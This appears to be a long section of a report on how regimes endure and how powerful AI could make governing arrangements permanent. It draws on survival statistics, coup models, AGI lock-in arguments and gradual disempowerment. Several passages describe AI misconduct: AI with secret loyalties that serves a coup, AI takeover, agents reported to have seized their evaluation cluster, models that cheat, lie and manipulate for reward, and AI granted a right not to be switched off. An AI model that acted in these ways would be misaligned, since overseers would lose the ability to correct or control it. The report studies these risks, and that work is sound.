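There is some evidence that governments under pressure buy more tools of control, as the landowning families do. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined records of facial-recognition purchases by Chinese local governments with data on local protests. Purchases rose after unrest. Where governments had bought more of the technology, good weather and other conditions that usually favour protest then led to less protest than they otherwise would have. The firms that won the contracts then developed more software, including commercial products, so unrest indirectly helped improve the tools used to suppress it.

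These results fit the idea that governments can use power to gain more power, but they are about local protests and don't show that the technology makes a national government last longer. A local government that buys cameras after a protest may also hire more police or quietly meet some of the protesters' demands, so the cameras' effect is hard to isolate.

Power can also persist without any technology of control. In a laboratory study, *Persistence of power* (2020), Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman had committees repeatedly divide a budget. In one version, the proposer was chosen at random each period. In the other, a successful proposer could keep that role as long as a majority supported it. When proposers could keep their position, the same people tended to stay in charge, coalitions were more stable, and long-run inequality was higher, although the standard theory predicted the same outcomes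 in both versions. Proposers still needed other members' votes, but they could keep those votes by sharing the budget with a majority and leaving out everyone else.

### When public opinion is for sale

A ruler who needs public support can also try to change what the public wants. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models what elites who can pay to shift public opinion would do as AI makes persuasion cheaper. There are two possible policies, and the elite can carry out the one it prefers only if at least half the public supports it. Its preference can change from one period to the next.

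Suppose the elite gains 1 in each period that it gets the policy it wants, and shifting a share *x* of the public costs it 10*x*². It wants the first policy today, and 70% of the public already supports it. But the elite has an even chance of wanting the second policy next period, and if support for the first were still 70%, it would have to spend 0.4 to bring that down to 50%. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best plan is to reduce support to about 64% now. The elite gains by weakening a majority that agrees with it because an evenly divided public costs less to push either way.

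Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster when persuasion is cheaper. He calls this polarisation, but means only that opinion is divided, not that the two sides hate each other.

Suppose a second elite governs next period and always wants the opposite of what the first one wants. It would spend at most 1 to get its way, which is enough to shift support by about 32 percentage points. If the first elite leaves support at 70%, the rival can always get its way, but if it raises support to 82%, the rival can't profitably reverse the majority. Kunievsky calls such positions *semi-lock* regions. The increase costs the first elite about 0.13. Because it has an even chance of still wanting the protected policy next period, the protection is worth 0.45 to it today. An elite that would lower support to 64% if it ruled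 alone therefore raises it to 82% when it expects a rival to take over.

Cheaper persuasion shrinks these regions if both sides have it. At a cost of 4*x*², the rival can afford to shift half the public, so only unanimous support is safe from it. At any lower cost, no majority is safe. Kunievsky's calculations for two elites that alternate in power over a long period show the same pattern. Large ranges of opinion are absorbing when persuasion is expensive, because neither side tries to change them. When persuasion is cheap, opinion moves towards an even split, and each elite can get its way while in power.

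In the model, the elites take turns in power whatever the public thinks, so it leaves out the most obvious reason for a government to shape opinion, staying in office. Kunievsky also gives both elites the same persuasion technology. A government that controlled the main AI systems or the platforms that carry their messages could have a large advantage over its rivals. If it could persuade people at a tenth of its rival's cost in the example, it would spend about 0.1 to raise support from 50% to 82%. The rival would have to spend at least as much as the policy was worth to undo the change.

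## How long governing arrangements have lasted

Myerson's island ruler lasted ten years on average because the example gave him a 10% chance of losing power each year. Historians and political scientists have recorded enough starting and ending dates to estimate such rates for real constitutions, rulers and states. They usually begin with a *survival curve*, which shows the share of a group still in place after each number of years. They estimate the exit rate for a given year by taking the arrangements in place at the start of that year and finding the share that ended during it. They count arrangements still in force when the data end as having lasted at least until then, because leaving them out would make the group look shorter-lived than it is.

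If an arrangement has a constant yearly exit rate *r*, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The *median* lifetime is the *t* at which this chance falls to one half. If half of all constitutions last more than 19 years, then (1 − *r*)^19 = 0.5, so *r* is about 3.6% a year. The average lifetime is 1/*r*, or about 28 years.

### Constitutions, rulers and regimes

The figure of 19 years comes from Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). An earlier account of the same project, the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), gives an average of 16 years for some 760 constitutions since 1789, with about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. The 19- and 16-year figures probably differ because they treat constitutions still in force differently. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), also by Elkins, Ginsburg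 and Melton, found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. But a new constitution needn't mean new rulers. The Soviet Union twice replaced its constitution while the Communist Party stayed in power.

Rulers can also fall while the arrangement survives. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 emperors died violently, but the Romans kept replacing them with other emperors. In Svolik's data on postwar dictatorships, regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means. The median dictator held power for about three and a half years.

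*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) separates regimes from rulers by defining a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. When Hosni Mubarak succeeded the murdered Anwar Sadat in Egypt, the same group stayed in charge, so the regime continued. The data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. About 2% of monarchies failed each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes.

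More than half of these breakdowns led to another autocracy. Iran's monarchy fell in 1979 and a clerical regime replaced it, so an Iranian who wanted a different ruling group got one, while an Iranian who wanted democracy didn't. If regimes fail at 4.8% a year, which matches a median of 14 years, and half of the failures lead to another autocracy, the country leaves autocracy at only 2.4% a year. The median period of unbroken autocracy would then be about 28 years. Geddes and colleagues calculate 28 years from one widely used measure of democracy and 23 from another. (The close match is partly luck, because failure rates differ so much between types of regime.)

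How an autocracy ends also seems to affect whether democracy follows. Fewer than one in five autocracies that fell to force, such as a coup, an uprising or an invasion, gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through an election or a rule change by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that the same conditions may explain both the use of force and the failure to democratise.

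*Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) estimates how long countries stay democratic or autocratic. It uses data that score countries each year from 1800 to 2018 on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. Klimm estimates the yearly chance of moving from each score to every other, then simulates 100,000 countries starting from each end of the scale. In the simulations, the median full democracy takes 244 years to become autocratic, and the median full autocracy takes 69 years to become democratic. The 244-year figure is longer than the 219 years of data, so it depends heavily on the assumption that the yearly chances stay fixed.

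The table converts these durations into yearly rates, assuming in every case that the rate is constant.

| What ends | Typical duration | Yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| An autocratic leader's time in power | 7 years (average) | 14% |
| A military or personal dictatorship | 8 years (median) | 8.3% |
| An autocratic regime of any type | 14 years (median) | 4.8% |
| A national constitution | 19 years (median) | 3.6% |
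| Unbroken autocracy since 1946 | 23 to 28 years (median) | 2.4% to 3.0% |
| Autocracy, starting from the most autocratic score | 69 years (median) | 1.0% |
| Democracy, starting from the most democratic score | 244 years (median) | 0.3% |

The rates differ by a factor of about 50, largely because the rows use different definitions of an ending. People may call autocracy fragile because they are thinking of the first row, or durable because they are thinking of the sixth.

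### Whether old arrangements are safer

A constant rate is an assumption, and studies disagree about it. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) cites an earlier study of 42 ancient empires that supported it, finding that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that among 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, so some states lasted for millennia. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a second database of 291 societies, but its title overstates the result, because a state that reaches age 200 faces about the same risk in the next year as one that reaches 400.

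This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that in some countries the risk started high, fell, then rose again, while other countries showed different patterns.

The risk measured for a group can also change with age even if no member's risk does. Suppose half of all new regimes have a constant 10% chance of ending each year and the other half have a constant 1% chance. The group's exit rate begins at 5.5%. After 50 years nearly all the fragile regimes are gone, and the rate among the survivors is about 1.1%. This sorting makes a rising risk harder to detect, which strengthens the finding about the first two centuries. Individual states could also still be growing weaker during the later plateau.

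The lists have gaps that could bias the estimates in either direction. States that fell within a few years left fewer records, so the measured risk for young states may be too low, which could explain part of the rise in risk with age. Geddes's original 1999 classification left out autocracies that lasted less than three years, though the newer data include them. Kemp excluded 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. Two of them, Venice and the Papal States, each lasted roughly a thousand years.

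Kemp's database also counts events ranging from a complete collapse to a change of dynasty as the end of a state, so a state can end in the data while its form of government continues. Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years, according to a researcher quoted by Washington State University, but rule by emperors lasted, with interruptions, from 221 BC to 1912.

### What a record without exits can show

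In 1997, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi published a result that looked like evidence of an absorbing state. *Modernization: Theories and Facts* reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 prices, the level of Argentina in 1975. Between 1950 and 1990, 32 democracies had spent a total of 736 years above that income.

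A record with no exits puts an upper limit on the exit rate. If the yearly exit rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no exit in *n* regime-years (one regime observed for one year) is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 736 regime-years the limit is about 0.4% a year. The record was therefore compatible with rich democracies lasting about 245 years on average.

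Even this limit is too generous. The calculation requires a line chosen in advance, but Przeworski and Limongi drew theirs at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, so no democracy in their data could have fallen above it. The calculation also assumes that the regime-years are independent. Many of the 32 democracies were allies of the United States during the Cold War, so a single change in world politics could have endangered several of them at once.

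Whether the rule has since been broken depends on what counts as the end of a democracy. A coup removed Thailand's elected government in 2006, when the country's income was close to the line. Hungary's income was well above the line in 2020, when the V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that rates countries' political systems, reclassified it as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections aren't free and fair enough for a democracy. But Przeworski and Limongi's definition depends mainly on whether rulers can lose contested elections, and by that standard Hungary may well have remained a democracy.

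Several richer countries have since moved in the same direction without reaching autocracy. The V-Dem Institute finds that nearly a quarter of the world's nations were becoming less democratic in 2025, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the summary of its 2026 report, reproduced by beSpacific, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The summary lists 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The previous edition listed 91 autocracies, according to *Autocracies outnumber democracies for the first time in 20 years*, by Democracy Without Borders. Many countries could have moved in both directions and still produced a net change of one, so these totals don't show how often countries leave autocracy.

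Whether a state looks absorbing depends partly on how researchers treat transitions that nobody has observed. If they estimate an exit rate by dividing exits by regime-years, a state with no recorded exits gets a rate of zero and looks absorbing. Klimm instead adds a small fraction of an imaginary observation to every possible transition, including staying in the same state, so a state with 736 regime-years and no exits gets an estimated exit rate of about 0.13% a year. This is reasonable, since an event can be possible without having happened yet, but it rules out absorbing states regardless of the data. Klimm predicts that about 46% of countries will be full democracies in the long run and finds no evidence that every country will become a democracy and stay one, but the method could not have produced that result.

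The longest-lasting arrangements don't settle the matter either. The United States Constitution has been in force since 1789. At the 3.6% yearly exit rate for constitutions overall, its chance of lasting 237 years would have been about 1 in 5,700, so its true exit rate has probably been lower than average. But even if it hadn't been chosen for being the oldest, 237 years without an exit would rule out only yearly rates above 1.3%. Imperial rule in China lasted much longer and still ended.

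Governing arrangements are better candidates for permanence when they are defined more broadly. Individual states have ended throughout history, but the world has never been without states since the first ones formed about 5,000 years ago. Rule by states may be absorbing, or nearly so, on a world scale. It is also compatible with almost any kind of government, so we can predict little about how people will live even if we know it will last.

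The historical record is too short to show that any governing arrangement is close to permanent. If 200 countries had each kept the same arrangement for 5,000 years, that would be a million regime-years, and the yearly exit rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in ten million would take 30 million regime-years, or 200 countries observed for 150,000 years. A single world government would add only one regime-year per year. Even if every past regime of a given kind has ended, it is equally hard to prove from the record that none can be permanent, because a new arrangement might not face whatever ended the others.

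### When the causes of past exits disappear

A regime's exit rate is the sum of the rates of several causes. Suppose a regime has a 3% chance per year of falling to a coup, a 1% chance of falling to an invasion and a 1% chance of being reformed by its own leaders. It would then last about 20 years on average. If coups become impossible and nothing else changes, the rate falls from 5% to 2% and the average rises to 50 years. If all three causes disappear, the regime never ends. The historical rate would be 5% in each case, so we can't tell from it which causes can be removed.

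*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016, finds that the most common ways for a regime to end are coups and transformations guided by the rulers themselves. An arrangement would avoid both if its soldiers could not mount a coup and its rulers never wanted to change the system.

Breakdowns also come in waves, according to the same study, so rates that look stable over two centuries can be averages of very different periods. Many European democracies broke down in the 1930s. Geddes and colleagues find that the number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half at the end of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had both propped up friendly dictators during the Cold War, and those dictatorships had often looked secure because of this support. Similarly, a regime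 may look fragile mostly because it has hostile neighbours, and could last much longer without them.

Removing one cause may have less effect than the arithmetic in the example implies. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler argues that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. If a state is weak enough for a drought to bring it down, preventing the drought may only mean that it falls in the next war or succession dispute. The causes in the example would then not be independent, and removing one would raise the chance of ending by another. But this applies only while some trigger remains. Every regime in these data had human rulers who aged and human soldiers who could disobey, and nearly all had other societies outside their borders.

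## How powerful AI could remove past causes of regime change

Rulers have always needed people to fight, collect taxes and run offices, and those people could refuse. *Powerful AI* here means AI that can do nearly all of this work instead of people (some writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI). In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. If they are right, past rates of regime change are a poor guide to how long regimes that run on such AI would last.

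The argument has three premises: that people can store a goal without losing any of it, that institutions run by AI will keep pursuing that goal, and that a dominant power can stop everyone else from interfering.

### Storing a goal

After the drafters of a written constitution die, no one can ask them how it applies to cases they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a goal as a mind that later generations can question. This could be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simple version, in which a regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

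Keeping the stored data intact is probably the easiest part. A system can keep several copies of every digit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of eleven about once in 2.3 billion. Better error-correcting codes need much less storage. Computers can also correct errors while they calculate, and Finnveden and colleagues cite results showing that a calculation of *w* steps needs only about *w* log *w* steps with error correction.

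These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer can destroy every copy stored on it. The institution would therefore have to spread copies around the world, and eventually into space. Only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

### Keeping to the goal

An AI's behaviour could change even if its data is stored perfectly, because its goals could shift as it learns. An institution that acts in a changing world has to keep learning. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI goals are spread out in the same way, new experience could alter them without any hardware error. Goals also depend on concepts, and an AI built to preserve democracy might come to understand "democracy" differently.

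Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of its original AI for each important decision, reset routine systems often, and have well-tested systems supervise those that have learned more. It could also put a question to many copies with different backgrounds and follow the majority. If 11 copies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if there is a 1% chance that all the copies share a flaw that makes them misjudge the case, the error rate stays at or above about 1% however many copies vote. Shared flaws seem more dangerous for copies of one model than for a committee of people.

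An institution that feared drift enough could ban the kinds of reasoning that might cause it, or halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely.

All of this assumes that someone has solved the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of it, because human-level AI would be enough, its goals need only be close to those of its creators, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems and so have time for slow, expensive methods. But a government that is still racing its rivals can't ban their systems or take its time over alignment, and it may have to rely on AI it doesn't understand to become dominant.

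### Defending it

A dominant institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its control. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would take few resources, because the institution's loyal AI systems could far outnumber everyone else and watch them as closely as necessary. Their argument assumes that the institution starts out dominant because most of the leading economic and military powers jointly founded and armed it.

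They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and are somewhat less sure that AI would keep to its goal. They know of no credible objection to total stability but admit they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. If no alien civilisation intervenes, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates cover only feasibility, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to build such a society or manage to.

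### Four causes of past instability

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why governments have failed to last.

| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One power dominates the world, or a world government forms |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine stops ageing, or AI that doesn't age takes over decisions |
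| Technological change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | No major inventions remain, or one power is too far ahead for an invention to matter |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it succeed | Loyal AI replaces human supporters and can overpower the population |

Foreign societies can destabilise a government without invading. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A regime that could defeat every army might still have to hide or remove such societies.

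AI could produce a dominant power if growth keeps accelerating. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy's size after *t* periods is e^(t²), and one country is one period ahead of another on the same path. The leader's economy is 20 times as large as its rival's after one period and about 150 times as large after two. With steady exponential growth, e^t, it would always be 2.7 times as large. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies are currently within a few months of one another, but argues that the situation would be very precarious if AI began to speed up its own development.

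Stopping ageing might not, by itself, keep dictators in power much longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Adding four years to the seven-year average in the last section would lower the yearly exit rate from 14% to about 9%. Caplan, by contrast, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, since a few dictators who die in office after long reigns can affect a country's direction more than many who lose power early.

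A dominant power could stop new technology from causing regime change well before inventors ran out of ideas. New weapons or ways of organising have helped some groups overtake others mainly when the groups were close enough in strength for the advantage to matter. But the power would first have to become dominant while surviving the most rapid technological change in history.

Automation could remove the soldiers and officials who might join a coup, and it could give the regime enough force to defeat everyone else. In the earlier protest model, a regime falls if the share of citizens who protest equals or exceeds its strength. Automated police could raise that strength above 1, so the regime would survive even if every citizen protested. Better communication and trust could have ended the autocracy in the first section, but they could not bring down this regime.

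Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, points out that money matters as well as force. States have depended on taxes from people who had to be willing to pay, and they may soon be able to raise revenue from the output of data centres instead. (Ordinary people could lose influence in this way without anyone seizing power, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue. The next section covers that possibility.)

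Removing only some of the causes leaves a regime far from permanent. Without coups or invasions, the regime in the last section's example would still last only 100 years on average, because its own leaders might reform it. It would last a million years on average only if the total chance of it ending, from all remaining causes, were one in a million per year.

Reform by rulers is missing from the four causes listed by Finnveden and colleagues, who don't claim that their list is complete. A ruler who never ages can still change his mind. He could keep this from changing the regime by giving control to AI systems he can't override, but then he would no longer rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people might alter their own minds to make their beliefs harder to change, and never undo the alteration.

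### Coups with few accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than top human experts could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

An army of loyal machines would make a usurper less likely to lose power after the coup, because he could replace even the people who had helped him. The ruler in Myerson's island model had to promise his captains most of his income, but a ruler whose machines can't desert wouldn't have to. Strikes might also stop working if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

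Secret loyalties would make a plot harder to detect. In the earlier example of a dictator who needs three steps to become secure, 34% of attempts succeeded when each step carried a 30% risk of discovery. If AI officials carried out the steps under secret instructions and the risk fell to 5%, 86% would succeed. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive whose AI workforce was already loyal to him could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal too, without anyone else knowing.

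Exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, hacking and persuasion would raise the holder's chance of success (*p* in the earlier power-sharing example) and leave everyone else less able to resist. The holder could use the AI to gain power gradually until a coup became possible. In Kunievsky's model, exclusive access would mean that only one elite could persuade people easily.

These dangers reinforce one another. Historically, autocratic regimes have lost power at a rate of 4.8% a year. If a successful usurper in the power-sharing example faced that rate, a partner with an equal share and a yearly discount factor of 0.99 would not try to seize full power, even if he were certain to succeed. If loyal AI cut the rate to 0.1%, he would try whenever his chance of success exceeded 55%. Secret loyalties and exclusive access would make it easier to reach that chance of success.

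Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that mostly work by lowering *p*. They want AI projects to check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent groups, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. If a coup needed the help of systems from three providers, and each provider had an independent 20% chance of having sold systems loyal to the plotters, the chance that all three had would be 0.8%. As with the stored copies, this works only if the chances are independent. Three providers that all built on the same model would offer much less protection.

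### Promises that machines enforce

Many of the deals in earlier sections failed because no one could make a future ruler keep a promise. The landowners, for example, kept their council because they expected a republic to stop paying them. The promise to pay them would be credible if an AI system collected the revenue and made the payments, and no one could reprogram it alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably restrict their automated armies to obey a treaty, or have independent "treaty bots" enforce it. Either arrangement could remove a group's reason to start a war when it expects to grow weaker. The citizens in the earlier example couldn't credibly promise to leave the elite 70% once they were strong, but they could if neither side's army were able to break the agreement.

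Powerful AI could also make lock-in easier to agree on. Finnveden and colleagues consider disagreement among powerful groups a much bigger obstacle to lasting institutions than cost. They suggest that such groups might build AI systems whose goals represent a compromise between them, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. Similarly, a very patient elite would accept a constitutional monarchy only with a nearly permanent veto over democracy, which AI might be able to guarantee more reliably than human institutions usually can.

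MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could design an agreement that would continue indefinitely even if both parties came to regret it. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 3 per period without a treaty and 5 with one. Each period, there is a 2% chance that conditions change permanently, after which the treaty gives each country only 1.

| Discount factor | No treaty | Irrevocable treaty | Treaty they can end by mutual consent |
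|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 44 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 234 | 367 |

More patient countries refuse the irrevocable treaty, but less patient ones sign it if they have no better option, even though from some point on it will hurt both of them in every period. So the governments most willing to make permanent commitments may be those that care least about the distant future.

Letting the two countries cancel by mutual consent is better for both in this example, but it can undermine agreements that depend on punishment. After a breach, both sides may prefer to skip a punishment that would hurt them both, as in Farrell and Maskin's model of renegotiation, and a country that expects this has less reason to comply. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI could let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation also hurt that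 country. The threat would deter attacks because no one could call off the retaliation, but this also means that no one could stop it after a false alarm.

A fixed end date limits the damage from a bad agreement without allowing either side to escape punishment before then, but it doesn't help people outside the agreement in the meantime. If the 1861 amendment to protect slavery had taken effect with an enforcer that no later majority could overrule, the people it harmed would have had no legal or political way to undo it.

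### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from the newsletter of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will end up in control of the future. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI systems faithfully carry out their controllers' intentions. The estimate combines gut judgements with a simple model that also relies on them, and its ranges are wide.

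More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it. That seems a sensible reason to worry more about governments, but it depends on officials noticing in time and not wanting to take part.

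The overall chance depends heavily on the conditions. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it did, would put the overall chance from these routes at about 8%. A few people who gained control might also share power again or lose it, so their control wouldn't necessarily amount to lock-in. A much larger group could lock in its values too.

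Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of a takeover by AI itself at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This estimate can't simply be added to the 23%, which concerns a different way of losing control and assumes the alignment problem is solved.

### Would rivals keep the world changing?

Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could greatly reduce instability from ageing, generational change, disorder and natural disasters. He is less sure about competition between societies, which the economist Robin Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, emphasised in a critique of his argument. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from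 abroad.

Karnofsky gives three reasons why this competition might end. A lead of a few months in AI could become equivalent to a lead of several centuries in technology, the major powers could agree to divide up space, or settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack. Any one of these would be enough to end it, but all three are guesses about technologies that don't exist. If competition continued, no government could count on lasting forever, though the competition itself might, as in his example in the first section.

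### Does faster change make regimes less secure?

AI could also shorten governments' lives by speeding up whatever destabilises them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At the historical rate of regime change, 4.8% per year, a regime has a 61% chance of surviving ten years. If it faced a century's worth of danger in that time, its chance would fall to 0.7%.

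But a regime's defences might improve faster too. Suppose its risk of ending each year starts at 5% and halves every decade as it becomes more secure. The risks over all future years add up to about 1, so its chance of lasting for ever is about 37%. If threats and defences both developed ten times as fast, the regime would face ten times the yearly risk for a tenth of the time, and its chance of lasting for ever would stay the same. If only the threats developed faster, the total risk would be 10 and the chance would fall to about one in 22,000.

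Which case is more realistic depends on how much of the government still consists of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare faster technological progress to a world where technology develops at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Leaders would then be under great pressure to let AI make decisions for them. Finnveden and colleagues similarly conclude that people might have to make society much more stable just to stay safe and keep their influence for the rest of their natural lives, and that once they had done so, making it even more stable might take little extra effort. Rapid change could therefore destroy many regimes and still encourage the surviving ones to make themselves permanent.

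### Could AI help the opposition?

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, lists reasons power might stay widely distributed. AI progress could slow enough for competitors to catch up, commercial competition could give ordinary people access to very capable AI, and AI could make governments more transparent or make it easier to combine the preferences of millions of voters. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) adds that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements.

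AI could also help people resist. In the protest model, citizens turned out only against regimes with a strength below 0.3, because protesting reduced their payoff by 0.7. If AI helped them organise safely and shrank that loss to 0.4, the cut-off would rise to 0.6, and many regimes that now survive would fall. AI still wouldn't help them against a regime with a strength above 1. It therefore helps the opposition most before a government has automated its police and army, and a government that understands this has a reason to restrict the opposition's use of AI early.

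80,000 Hours also points out that preventing extreme concentration of power is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most powerful people, who might otherwise lose out to their rivals. But a shared interest wasn't enough to end the autocracy in the first section. The rivals also need to recognise the danger in time and trust one another to act on it.

### Can rulers rely on the machines?

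No one can yet build AI as obedient as these arguments require, which is the most immediate reason to doubt them. In an incident known as the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks this unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, although the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. He argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes train them to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no proposed remedy is reliable yet. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with such systems might face a coup by the AI instead.

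Even if AI were unreliable, bad regimes wouldn't necessarily end as often as they used to. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people keep building more capable systems without solving the alignment problem, the likely result is permanent rule by AI with goals its makers didn't intend. That would remove the human ruler without returning power to his subjects.

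## How reliance on AI could become irreversible without a seizure of power

The coups and permanent treaties in the last section all needed someone who wanted lasting control. People could also lose the ability to change their institutions through a long series of ordinary decisions, such as a firm replacing its clerks with AI because the AI is cheaper, even if nobody making those decisions wanted lock-in. It is less clear whether the result would be an absorbing state or just one that is very hard to leave.

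### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues call the broadest version of this *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people further influence, since a government that ruins its workers loses its tax revenue. This influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. AI that did the work better and more cheaply would remove it, even without a sudden jump in capabilities or a plan by anyone to take power.

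The loss in one system then makes the others harder to correct:

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with AI, and firms that refuse lose business to those that don't | Argued from competition |
| Governments get more revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less reason to serve citizens | Argued, with a rough parallel in oil states |
| Firms use their profits to win friendlier laws and attitudes | Argued |
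| AI shapes more of what people believe and makes it harder for them to organise | Partly measured |
| With weaker laws and customs in their way, firms replace workers faster | Argued |

The second step has a parallel in *rentier states*, which fund themselves from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, relies on the same parallel and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to. But oil states differ from other countries in many ways, and they still need human soldiers and officials.

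The fourth step has the most direct evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) reviews experiments in which language models changed people's opinions through conversation, search results and writing suggestions. The study of Chinese facial-recognition purchases described earlier also found that the technology weakened local protest. These studies measure single links in the loop, and the full loop is still supported only by argument.

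### Costly to reverse, or impossible?

GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, asks how gradual disempowerment could become permanent even if developers knew how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked, though some systems in use might still lack this feature. GideonF doesn't count an economy of fully automated firms as permanent disempowerment, however long it lasts, if each firm has a human owner who could switch it off, because the owners could still agree to act together. By this report's definition, such an economy could still be locked in if that agreement were unlikely enough.

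GideonF describes eight ways reliance on AI could become permanent, and several need no bad intent. Legislators might give AI systems a right not to be switched off, perhaps protected by a clause that no one may amend. Firms whose owners sometimes overrule their AI might also lose out to firms whose owners never do. Suppose the firms that overrule their AI grow by 5% a year and the others by 8%. If the slower-growing firms start with 90% of the economy, their share falls to 69% after 50 years, 35% after 100 and 3% after 200. A law that cut the faster firms' annual growth by three percentage points would stop the decline at any time, provided that people could still pass and enforce it.

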